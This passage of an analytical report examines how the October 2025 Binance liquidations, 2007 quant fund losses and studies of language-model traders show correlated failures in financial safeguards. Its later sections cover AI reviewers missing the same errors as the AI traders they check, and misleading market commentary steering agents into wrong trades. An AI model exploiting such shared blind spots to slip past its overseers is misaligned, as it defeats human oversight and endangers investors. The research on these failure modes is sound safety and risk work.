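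Suppose a customer has posted 10,000 USDe as collateral and has lost $6,700 on futures. With USDe at $1, the account has $3,300, well above an assumed minimum of $500. When USDe falls to 71 cents on the exchange, the account appears to have only $400, which is below the minimum, so the liquidation engine closes the futures position. The exchange then sells the USDe to cover the loss, but the price has fallen to 65 cents. The sale raises only $6,500, and the insurance fund has to pay the missing $200. If enough accounts fail like this, the fund runs out and the exchange starts closing other customers' profitable positions.

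In this account, one bad price triggers two safeguards, the collateral check and the liquidation engine, and creates the loss that the other two, the insurance fund and automatic deleveraging, have to cover. Selling the collateral also pushes the price of USDe down further on the exchange, which can make the next customer fail the check. If the exchange had valued USDe at $1, its redemption value, the account would have passed and the exchange would have had no reason to close anything.

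Binance's compensation rule confirms part of this. According to The Block, it covered futures, margin and loan customers who had used the three tokens as collateral and were affected by the price falls between 21:36 and 22:16 UTC. The available figures don't break down the $188 million of bad debt by cause, so nobody outside Binance can say how much came from these tokens.

Unlock Blockchain reports that Binance pointed out that its futures liquidations use a "mark price", an average designed to filter out abnormal trades. This is a sensible safeguard, but it applies only to the value of the futures position, and the customer can still fail the check because of the price of the collateral.

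Days before the crash, Binance had announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by the assets behind them. After the crash, it added redemption prices to its calculations for the tokens and set a minimum price for USDe, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025). These changes would have helped in October, but they rely on the tokens remaining redeemable. If Ethena ever lost the assets behind USDe, the collateral check would still use at least the minimum price, and Binance would be lending against a token worth much less.

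### Did the token cause the crash?

Star Xu, the chief executive of the rival exchange OKX, thinks it did. In a post quoted in DL News' *Binance campaign triggered October crypto collapse, says OKX CEO*, he blamed "irresponsible marketing campaigns by certain companies". In September Binance had offered a 12% yearly return on USDe. According to BitPinas' *Binance, OKX Chiefs Clash Over $20B ‘10/10’ Market Crash*, Xu argued that customers repeatedly borrowed against their USDe to buy more, raising their return to as much as 70%. That takes leverage of nearly 6 even if borrowing is free. At that level, a 17% fall in USDe wipes out the customer's money, and USDe fell 35% on Binance.

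The order of events counts against Xu's theory as an explanation of the whole crash. Binance says that the market reached its low between 21:20 and 21:21 UTC and that the tokens fell severely only after 21:36. Binance has an obvious interest in this timing, but data from another exchange, Hyperliquid, support it. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) places the concentrated burst of deleveraging there between 21:16 and 21:21, at least 15 minutes before the tokens fell severely. CoinDesk reports a similar objection from Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly, who said that the trouble with USDe was confined to Binance while liquidations hit every exchange.

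Qureshi also blamed Binance for liquidating customers using a poor price feed. The two views are compatible, since the feed could have harmed Binance's customers without starting the crash. According to Cryptonewz (2026), Binance said in its January 2026 review that about 75% of liquidations happened before the errors in its index. Some of the remaining quarter would have happened anyway, so a quarter is an upper limit on the share that the bad prices caused.

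Binance attributed the crash to a shock from the wider economy that hit a market with too much borrowing and too few buyers. MEXC's *Binance Reveals Truth Behind October 10 Crypto Flash Crash* (2026) adds that market makers' systems withdrew automatically, much as many firms' systems had in US shares in 2010. Congestion on the Ethereum network also slowed the traders who normally keep a token's price in line across exchanges, so prices could drift far apart. Binance's *Statement on Recent Market Volatility and Latest Developments in User Protection Measures* acknowledges brief technical failures after 21:18, and insights4vc says technical failures stopped many traders from adding collateral. A customer could therefore lose a position while holding enough money elsewhere to save it.

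Researchers have not settled how much of the fall came from the tariff news and how much from the forced sales. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) compares seven crypto crashes and labels this one as triggered from outside, because prices lacked a statistical warning sign that preceded five of the others. The paper cautions that the label does not establish a cause, and the crash of April 2025 showed the warning sign even though it also followed tariff news. Records of individual liquidations would help answer this question, but Binance no longer publishes them, so *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) has to infer forced sales from changes in open positions and the direction of trades.

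Binance paid about $283 million to affected customers within two days and later put the figure at over $328 million. Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026) reports a total of roughly $600 million, which combines these payments with a $300 million support programme. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, called the accusation that the company was responsible for the crash "far-fetched". Given the evidence about timing, he is probably right that Binance did not start the crash, but the payments and the changes to the price calculation show that it caused some of the harm.

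### Similar holdings and shared prices

The quantitative funds of 2007 had separate owners, staff and computers, and they may all have had correct prices. Their loss limits still depended on each other because the funds held similar shares and measured risk in similar ways. Fixing a data feed would not have made the limits independent. A fund could have reduced its exposure only by holding different shares or borrowing less, and it could not easily tell how many other funds held the same shares.

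In 2025, the token prices could harm customers with different futures positions. One customer could have bet on bitcoin rising and another on it falling, and both could have failed the same check because each had posted USDe as collateral. A better price source would have protected both, but it would not have stopped the wider crash under way at the time, in which forced sales on many exchanges lowered market prices and led to more forced sales.

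Frequent checks also made temporary losses more dangerous. Khandani and Lo note that a lender who values a portfolio continuously will make a margin call the first time it drops 20%, even if it recovers at once, while a lender who values it monthly may never notice the drop. In 2007, managers who waited until Friday recovered much of their loss. In 2025, an exchange could liquidate a customer's position within a minute, and the customer did not get it back if the token later recovered.

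Both kinds of dependence apply to funds that use AI. If two funds held the same falling shares, a leverage limit would make both sell, even if they ran unrelated AI systems that disagreed about where prices were going. A shared AI model could make funds more likely to hold the same shares, which is one of the concerns in Danielsson (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Do the sales at least protect the lender?

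A lender might reply that its limit exists to get its money back, not to protect market prices. In the two-fund example, this is a good defence. After the first 2% fall, a fund that sold nothing could survive a further drop of 10.7% before it owed more than it owned. A fund that sells down to its limit can survive a drop of 12.5%, and it regains that margin at the end of every later round. The fund's owners and everyone else holding the shares are worse off, but the lender is safer. Limits also discourage reckless borrowing, and Danielsson and colleagues acknowledge research that justifies value-at-risk limits on similar grounds.

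The defence holds only if the lender can sell before the cushion is gone and the price is right. In October 2025 so many positions needed closing at once that exchanges could not always close them, and they had to use their insurance funds and other customers' profits. Binance also closed positions that would have been sound at the tokens' redemption values. Those sales protected neither the market nor the exchange, which then paid hundreds of millions of dollars in compensation.

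Regulators have sometimes relaxed a safeguard because they considered forced sales the greater danger. Danielsson and Shin recount that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, UK authorities suspended for several weeks a test that required life insurers to show they could survive a further 25% fall in the market. The regulator relaxed the test again in 2002 to prevent forced sales of shares. Both times, regulators accepted more risk at each insurer to avoid a larger market fall that would hurt them all. Nobody could have made such a decision during Hyperliquid's 12 minutes of deleveraging, so an automated exchange would have to write any such exception into its rules in advance.

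Lenders can get much of the same protection by leaving more room before the limit. If each fund in the example had held $60 of shares against its $10 of equity, prices could have fallen almost 4.8% before it had to sell anything. This room works only if the fund may use it in a crisis. Danielsson and colleagues retell the economist Charles Goodhart's story about a traveller who arrives in a town late at night and finds a single taxi at the station. The driver refuses to take him because a local rule requires a taxi to be at the stand at all times.

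Funds are unlikely to leave enough room for losses unless someone requires it. Khandani and Lo argue that if all managers and lenders agreed to reduce leverage, each would be tempted to earn more by breaking the agreement while the others kept to it.

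## Simulated markets with language-model traders

Quantitative funds lost money together in 2007, probably because they held similar shares. Traders built on language models might also act together, because the models learned from much of the same text and may react to news in similar ways. Real markets offer little evidence on this yet. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, found no study that had applied market-wide measures of herding to agents trading live. Researchers have instead built artificial markets and let language models trade in them.

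In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) asked whether more capable models trade more alike and how that affects prices. Andrew Lo, one of the co-authors, also co-wrote the studies of August 2007.

### Splitting each order in two

If two traders both buy a share that is too cheap, their agreement is useful, since their buying moves the price towards what the share is worth. Ross and colleagues set this kind of agreement aside by splitting each order into two parts:

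order = λ × (value − price) + remainder

λ measures how strongly a trader usually responds to the gap between value and price. Suppose a share is worth $120 and trades at $100. A trader with a λ of 1.5 would normally buy 30 shares but buys only 22, so its remainder is −8. A second trader, with a λ of 1.2, would normally buy 24 but buys 18, so its remainder is −6. Both orders push the price toward $120, but both traders bought less than usual, perhaps because the price had been falling. If their remainders move together across many different situations, adding more traders like them will not average the effect away.

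The remainder includes every reaction that a linear response to the gap leaves out, and some of those reactions may be sensible. If the remainders are correlated, the models behave alike, but the shared behaviour could be good or bad.

### Seven models and 21 pairs

In the first experiment, which had no market, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios that varied the gap, the recent price trend, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Each model answered each scenario five times, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then calculated the correlation between the remainders of each pair of models, for 21 correlations in all.

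Next they tested whether the average capability of a pair of models predicted the pair's correlation, controlling for whether the same company had made both. They measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and Chatbot Arena, which rates models by which answers people prefer, though neither tests trading. In the table, t is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, and p is the probability of an effect at least that strong if there were no real effect.

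| Measure of capability | Effect of capability | Effect of a shared provider | Variation explained by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena rating | t = 3.94, p = 0.001 | p = 0.39 | 47.5% |
| MMLU-Pro score | t = 4.88, p < 0.001 | p = 0.28 | 58.0% |

Pairs of more capable models agreed more, and sharing a provider did not significantly predict agreement. A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over any number of models could not reduce this below 0.010, whereas independent remainders would have averaged out to almost zero.

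The p values for capability probably overstate the evidence, because the 21 pairs overlap. Each model appears in six of them, so one unusual model can affect more than a quarter of the data. Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models tested, scores lowest on both measures and well below the rest on one. A weak model may also answer erratically, and erratic answers correlate poorly with other models' answers, even after averaging. Capable models would then agree more partly because they are less noisy. Ross and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

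The result on providers is weaker still. The list has eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The panel used seven of them, so only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. With so few, even a sizeable effect could go undetected, so the result does not support Ross and colleagues' argument that using more providers would not address the main cause of correlated failures.

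*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of model did matter in prediction markets, where traders bet on the right answer to a question. Errors had an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. By the paper's calculation, ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The two studies can both be right, because Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model, whereas the panel compared different models from one company. Begin and colleagues also used small models and quiz questions about common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike.

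Begin and colleagues suggest a cause that the panel could not test, which is that companies train models to give the kind of answer people prefer. This training raised the error correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a model with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one with 70 billion. The larger model also became more accurate, from 68% to 78%, so a firm that tested it alone would have seen the improvement and missed the rise in correlation.

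### Accurate signals and misleading commentary

For the second experiment, Ross and colleagues built a market in one asset. The asset's true value began at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and dropped to 90 after two thirds. Some traders were language models, which received a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. The rest were noise traders, which bought and sold at random. Net buying raised the price and net selling lowered it. Each market used only one family of models, and the researchers ran each condition five times.

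The pricing error, or average gap between price and value, fell steadily as language models replaced noise traders. The models all traded towards the value, so the price adjusted faster. Errors were smaller with models that placed larger orders for a given gap.

The researchers then added eight market comments to every agent's instructions in every round. In one version the comments were mixed, and the models still priced the asset better than noise traders alone. In the other, all eight said the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. The pricing error then grew with the number of language models, and when they made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone.

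| Model | λ with accurate information | Pricing error with accurate information | Orders in the right direction with misleading commentary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash or Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 | 68% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 | 42% |

Every order the models placed was in the right direction when the comments were mixed, but when the comments were misleading, fewer than half of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three models, were.

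The misleading comments also instructed agents to trade on the lower value, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that capable models are riskier together. An agent that obeyed would have cut an estimate of $120 to between $92 and $96, and sold at $100 when it should have bought. The experiment therefore partly measures how well the models follow instructions, and more capable models may follow them better. A fairer test would give agents the false story without telling them how to trade on it.

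There were also only three misleading-commentary runs per condition. Each market held a single family of models, so the simulation didn't test the agreement between different companies' models that the panel had measured. It also didn't vary the agreement while keeping everything else the same. Real markets have many assets, and their traders adapt when someone is persistently wrong.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model in either experiment, was below the frontier by late 2026. Newer models might agree with each other even more, or might be better at rejecting false commentary. The finding that shared information can help or harm, depending on whether it is true, seems more likely to hold for them than the five-to-sevenfold figure.

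### A run on a fund

The risk looks different in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, published in May 2026. The paper compares language models with Q-learning, a simpler kind of AI that learns by trial and error and resembles methods already common in algorithmic trading. The agents had to decide whether to take their money out of a mutual fund before others did; they did not trade shares.

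The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom may leave early. An investor who leaves gets $1. One who stays gets a share of what the fund earns, which depends on the strength of its investments, θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The fund must sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, so each departure hurts the investors who stay. If W investors leave, staying pays

(50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ dollars

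When θ is below 0.5, everybody should leave. Above about 0.77, staying is better even if every other active investor leaves. Between these values, the better choice depends on how many others leave. At a θ of 0.6, staying pays $1.20 if nobody leaves and about 79 cents if the other 29 do. The two choices pay the same when 20 others leave.

The Q-learning agents trained for 500,000 episodes in each of 25 separate rounds. They all settled on leaving when θ was below about 0.558 and staying when it was above. The language-model investors were 30 separate calls to one model, DeepSeek's R1, with identical prompts and the randomness setting at zero. They agreed when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but in the middle range some left and others stayed. According to their written reasoning, they split because some expected the others to stay, while others assumed an even chance or planned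 for the worst.

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. Instead of a steady 2θ, the fund paid $2 with probability θ and otherwise nothing. The average payment was the same, and the language models behaved almost as before. The Q-learning agents began to leave funds they should have stayed in, with strengths up to about 0.85.

The cause is the way the algorithm learns. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody leaves, so that staying pays $1.60 on average. Each time the agent stays, it moves its estimate of that payoff a tenth of the way towards what it just received. Five defaults in a row lower the estimate from $1.60 to 94 cents, which is less than the $1 for leaving. The probability of five in a row is about 1 in 3,000, but the agent trains for hundreds of thousands of episodes. Once it prefers to leave, it rarely finds out what staying would have paid. Psychologists call this the hot-stove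 effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. A default also hits every investor who stayed, so many agents come to underestimate the payoff from staying at the same time.

The language models' disagreement does not necessarily contradict the finding that capable models act alike, because the two studies measured different things. Ross and colleagues averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out the kind of variation between runs that split the DeepSeek investors. The misleading commentary in their study also pointed in one direction, whereas either of two answers is defensible for a fund of middling strength. Copies of a model may therefore agree when their information favours one answer and differ when it does not.

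In a further test that fits this reading, Anand and colleagues gave each language-model investor its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. Having different information made the investors' reasoning more alike, so that they all reasoned in the same way and left only if their estimate fell below a cutoff.

The two studies also differ on which AI is more dangerous. In the fund, language models were the steadier investors, and the simpler algorithm caused the worst runs. That comparison rests on one language model and three rounds. The wording of the prompt also made some difference, since fewer language-model investors chose the option equivalent to leaving when the researchers removed every mention of a fund. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary by the same economists that the ECB published but that doesn't represent its views, suggests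 that tools such as circuit breakers may be needed to limit withdrawals in a crisis.

### Acting alike without copying

Some evidence suggests that language models herd less than people do. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) gave four language models an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals. Each participant received a private hint about an asset's value and could see what earlier participants had done. The models traded on their own hint in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals. They set their hint aside because of earlier trades in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals, and when they did, they tended to trade against the crowd.

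This is good evidence against herding in which traders copy each other, but it provides little evidence about traders who reach the same decision separately. In the experiment, the hints were private and could differ, so following them kept the traders' decisions from converging. But if every agent reads the same headline, each can rely entirely on its own information and still place the same order. Hansen and Lee make this distinction and leave the effects of shared models to other research.

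Acting alike can also cost the traders money. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) describes a game in which the less crowded of two sides wins each round. Some agents used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used a cheaper version. One Pro agent among 11 did slightly better than its rivals, but two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the agents using the cheaper model. The researchers gave each agent a private random number to help it choose differently from the others, but few choices followed the number, and the advantage did not return. This was a small pilot with one pair of models. If the pattern holds, firms would have a commercial reason to avoid the model that everyone else uses, though they may not know which one that is.

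Even a market with several models may not stay diverse when news arrives. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) set up markets with 15 agents, five each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and changed only the wording of a layoff announcement. Mistral agents placed 17.5% of the orders in that round when the text was plain and factual, and 57.4% when it was longer and explanatory. With the longer text, the agents as a whole also went from net selling to net buying.

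In a larger follow-up with six new events, Li and Bandyopadhyay kept the facts the same and added one favourable and one unfavourable opinion. This shifted an average of 21% of orders from one family to another, or 14% when they repeated the test with different wording. The same families gained under both wordings in only three of the six events. An exchange could therefore know exactly which models its members use and still be unable to predict which ones would trade after the next announcement. The models tested were small. Adding the opinions also made the text longer, so length may explain part of the effect.

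### Many similar orders at one check

Neither Ross and colleagues nor Anand and colleagues tested safeguards. Their results show what a check may have to handle, but not how often it would fail. Firms usually set limits based on how one trading program behaves, and a limit that suits one agent may do little when hundreds place the same order.

Suppose a broker has 400 customers with agents, each of which sells a given share in 5% of five-minute periods. If the agents act independently, the broker will receive an average of 20 sell orders per period, with a standard deviation of about 4. An alarm set at 40 orders would almost never go off by mistake. If the agents' decisions have a correlation of just 0.1, the average is still 20 but the standard deviation rises to about 28, so 40 orders is no longer unusual. If one headline makes all the agents sell, the broker receives 400 orders. A limit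 on the size of each account's orders would not block any of these, because none is larger than usual.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, tested checks against this kind of selling. They asked three language models what they would do with 300 shares in various situations, then simulated hundreds of agents that made the same choices. After one false headline about the company, most or all of each model's answers were to sell, nearly always the whole position. With 400 agents, the price fell by at least 5% in every run. They also tested a crash that began with a large sale by someone else.

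The table gives the average largest fall in price with 400 agents that decide as a DeepSeek model did.

| Safeguard | After a false headline | In a crash that others started |
|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| Agents without safeguards | 9.6% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause (limit up-limit down) | 8.2% | 12.9% |
| Loss limit that stops the agent from trading | 3.6% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze on new orders after a sharp fall | 1.1% | 9.2% |
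| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 17.3% |

The exchange pause did not start in any of 300 headline runs. The agents decided at different times over four minutes, so their selling was spread out and the price band followed the market down, as in the slow decline described earlier. The 400 agents together held no more shares than a single large seller whose sales, spread over ten minutes, lowered the price by just 2.6%.

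Requiring a second source for news worked perfectly against the false headline but had no effect on the other crash, where the agents were reacting to prices. The check also depends on the sources being independent. When it missed the false headline for half of the agents, as it might if a second outlet had copied the first, the market crashed in 88% of runs.

A loss limit worked only if the agent stopped trading and kept its shares. When Wang and Saxena instead had agents sell their shares at the same 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs, through the same feedback as in the two-fund example.

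Using three different models did not prevent the headline crash, since all three tended to sell. Varying the timing made more difference. When each agent decided at its own interval of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in 13% of runs, but with 600 agents the rate returned to 97%. These results are for a thinly traded share. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash. Wang and Saxena put that at about 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported in September 2026, though all 1,500 would have to trade the same share in the same way.

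The automatic freeze did best overall, but it had two advantages it might lack in practice. Every agent in the simulation had one, whereas a real broker can freeze only its own customers. The simulated market also contained investors who always bought when the price fell below the asset's value, whereas many real buyers withdrew in May 2010.

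## Language models that check language-model traders

In some published designs for AI trading, one language model proposes a trade and another reviews it. The reviewer can read the news and the trader's reasons, so it might catch a bad trade that fixed limits would allow. But language models traded alike in simulated markets, so a reviewer could make the same mistake as the trader and approve the trade.

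### A trading firm made of language models

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system organised like a trading firm. Each role is a language model with its own instructions and tools.

| Role | What it reads | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts (company accounts, news, sentiment, price patterns) | Data from outside services | Written reports |
| Two researchers, one for buying and one against | The analysts' reports | A debate, from which a facilitator picks the prevailing view |
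| Trader | The reports and the result of the debate | A decision and a written justification |
| Three risk reviewers (aggressive, neutral, conservative) | The trader's decision and justification | A discussion of possible changes |
| Fund manager | The risk discussion | The final decision |

Xiao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for quick tasks such as fetching data, and its o1-preview for harder ones such as making decisions. According to an older version of Tauric Research's *TradingAgents* page, users needed access to OpenAI's models "for all the agents". Later versions let users choose another supplier, but the sample settings still name only one. The aggressive and conservative reviewers may therefore be the same model with different instructions, which change what it argues for but do not fill gaps in its knowledge.

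The risk reviewers also depend on the trader's account of its decision. If the trader misreads a report, its justification can repeat the misreading as fact. The reviewers can look up the analysts' reports in a shared record, but these are the same reports the trader used. The justification may also not give the real reasons for the trade. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites research showing that trading agents' stated reasoning is not a reliable account of how they decide.

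### A decision to buy Apple shares

Xiao and colleagues published a log of the system's decision on Apple for November 19, 2024, in which only the analysts fetch data. The sentiment analyst searched Reddit and found no significant posts, so it relied on scores from a data supplier. It reported strong positive sentiment for November 11 and 15. The supplier's data gave a count of three for the first day and two for the second, presumably the number of articles or posts behind each score, but the analyst left these counts out of its report. The aggressive reviewer cited both days as evidence for buying, and the neutral reviewer agreed that they "could signal favorable developments". None of the agents questioned the scores, and the fund manager listed positive sentiment among the reasons to buy.

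A second figure, the relative strength index, looks even weaker. It compares a share's recent rises with its recent falls on a scale from 0 to 100. The price analyst reported a value of 100 for November 5, which means the share had not fallen in the period measured. But the price data began on November 4, so the index was probably based on a single day's rise. The commodity channel index in the log supports this explanation. It was 66.67 on November 5, which is the value its formula gives for any rise when it has only two days of data.

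The reviewers' different instructions led them to disagree about whether such high readings signalled momentum or an overpriced share. The conservative reviewer made a reasonable case for waiting. But all three relied on the same figures, and none checked whether the readings were sound or fetched a longer price history.

Neither flaw shows that buying Apple was a mistake. Xiao and colleagues credit the risk reviewers with keeping losses manageable, but they report no run without the reviewers, so it is unclear how much the reviewers contributed. The main test covered three months of past prices, in which the system made between 23% and 27% on each of three shares. They say its gains were unusually steady because there were few setbacks in that period, which also means that the reviewers had few bad trades to stop.

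Such gaps are common in this field. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a benchmarking study that found some financial studies used short test periods when prices were rising. According to *TradeTrap* (2025), research on trading agents has focused on what they can do, with limited attention to their reliability.

### What a shared misreading costs

Suppose an AI trader makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 of them (4%) wrong. A reviewer that misses 10% of those errors lets 40 through, or 0.4% of all decisions. If the reviewer misreads information the same way the trader does and misses 60% of the errors, it lets 240 through, or 2.4% of all decisions.

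Even a careful second reviewer might miss 222 errors because it misreads the same news in the same way as the trader, while missing only 10% of the other 178. If the firm tested it on errors from another source, it might also miss 10% of those and look as good as the first reviewer.

### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured shared mistakes on two public leaderboards. One had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and the other had 71 models' answers to 14,042. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42% on the first leaderboard, compared with 13% for random mistakes, and 60% on the second, compared with 33%.

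After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 2 on the second. More accurate models also agreed more, even across companies. Buying models from two companies therefore does not guarantee that they will make different mistakes. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

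Kim's 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong. The 60% miss rate in the trading example is different because it covers all of the trader's errors, including those on which the reviewer would have been right. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) similarly measures how often two models are both wrong and, separately, how often they then give the same wrong answer.

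Suppose a reviewer works out its own answer and objects whenever the trader's differs. If the reviewer is wrong on half of the questions that the trader gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer to 60% of those, it misses 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of the trader's errors. In the example, where the trader is wrong on 4% of decisions, 1.2% of decisions would be uncaught errors. The true figure could be higher, because a reviewer that sees the trader's argument may be persuaded by it. A choice between buying, holding and selling also has only two wrong answers, so even unrelated mistakes would match about half the time.

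### Judges that favour similar models

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracy would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity score is about 0.42, where 0 means they agree no more than unrelated models would and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each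 model assigns to every option, not only its final choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models, without showing the judges the correct answers. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Part of the reason could be that capable models resemble capable judges, but after controlling for accuracy, the researchers still found a correlation between similarity and score of 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

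They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this holds for trading, upgrading both the trader and the reviewer could let more errors through. Suppose the upgrade cuts the trader's error rate from 4% to 2%, but the reviewer now misses 30% of the errors instead of 10%. The share of decisions that are uncaught errors then rises from 0.4% to 0.6%, even though the trader and the reviewer may each score better on their own tests.

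*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models as solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. Checkers were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from a model whose solutions resembled their own. More encouragingly, stronger models were more useful as checkers of unrelated models, though they gained little from checking their own work. An upgrade may therefore help a firm whose trading and reviewing models are unrelated, but do little for a firm that uses one model for both. The study covered only openly available models with at most 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for the strongest current models.

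### Results from 2026

More recent studies confirm that models from different companies share many errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The figure for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. A surprising event also pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, so some of the correlation may come from the questions rather than the models.

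In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The weaker models in the vote may explain part of that gap.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that 15 leading models were all wrong on about 3% of questions. That is far more often than the average correlation between pairs of models would predict, and the gap remained when the pool had only one model from each company. The estimate rests on only 22 questions across two tests, but it suggests that a firm could measure how often each pair of its reviewers fails together and still underestimate how often they all fail at once.

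The evidence on whether a different supplier helps is mixed. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors were strongly correlated, but not distinguishably more so within a model family than across families. This differs from Kim's result, perhaps because the tasks and models were different.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports an experiment closer to the work of a reviewer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, and planted 150 errors in them. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the errors, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 85. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so some of the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer,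 not just a different one. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work.

The mixed pair still missed 65 errors. Given how many each reviewer missed, we would expect about 54 if their failures were independent, and the failure correlation is about 0.31. Claude planted the errors deliberately, so the experiment measures whether two reviewers overlook the same errors, not whether a reviewer overlooks mistakes that the writer made unknowingly. The second kind of failure matters more for an AI trader and its reviewer, and it could well be more common. Song used a program to match the reviewers' findings to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand.

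No known study measures how often an AI trader and its AI reviewer fail together on real orders. The figures above come from exam questions, forecasts and documents, so none gives a miss rate that a trading firm could use. Researchers may soon have suitable data, since *Vibe-Trading* (2026) reports that tests of financial agents now extend to live trading. They would also need someone to decide which orders were errors without relying on profit, because a mistaken trade can make money. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of medical image questions, offers a useful comparison. Each checker judges answers known to be wrong, some its own and some from other models, without being told which model wrote them.

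### What an AI reviewer can add

Even the weaker reviewer in the trading example stops 160 of the 400 errors, and fixed limits might have caught none of those 160. A reviewer that reads the customer's request might also detect the contradiction in the earlier example, where the agent buys more shares in chip makers after being told to cut them. Nobody could write a rule in advance for every such request.

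AI reviewers may also help when a trading system changes over time. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) points out that fixed rules limit what a system may do but do not show whether how it makes decisions has drifted since the firm approved it. A reviewer that compares each trade with the fund's stated strategy might detect this drift while every order is still within the fixed limits.

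A reviewer also raises false alarms. If the better reviewer in the example wrongly blocks 5% of the 9,600 sound decisions, it raises 480 false alarms, more than the 360 errors it catches. Somebody has to separate the false alarms from the real errors. One trader at Citigroup described how often such warnings appeared. In Song's experiment, only about 30% of the findings from the two reviewers in the mixed pair matched a planted error, although some of the others may have been real defects.

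An AI reviewer is most useful as an addition to fixed limits. If the firm lets the reviewer approve exceptions to those limits, a misreading it shares with the AI trader can let a bad trade past both safeguards.

### Three ways to reduce shared errors

A firm can change the reviewer's model, its information or the kind of check it performs. Each change removes a different dependence.

| Change | Dependence it removes | Dependence that can remain |
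|---|---|---|
| A different model | Mistakes particular to the trader's model | Mistakes common to most models, and faulty data that both use |
| Different information | Faulty data and the trader's own account | The same misreading of correct information |
| A different kind of check | Misreadings by language models | Faulty data, if the check uses the same source |

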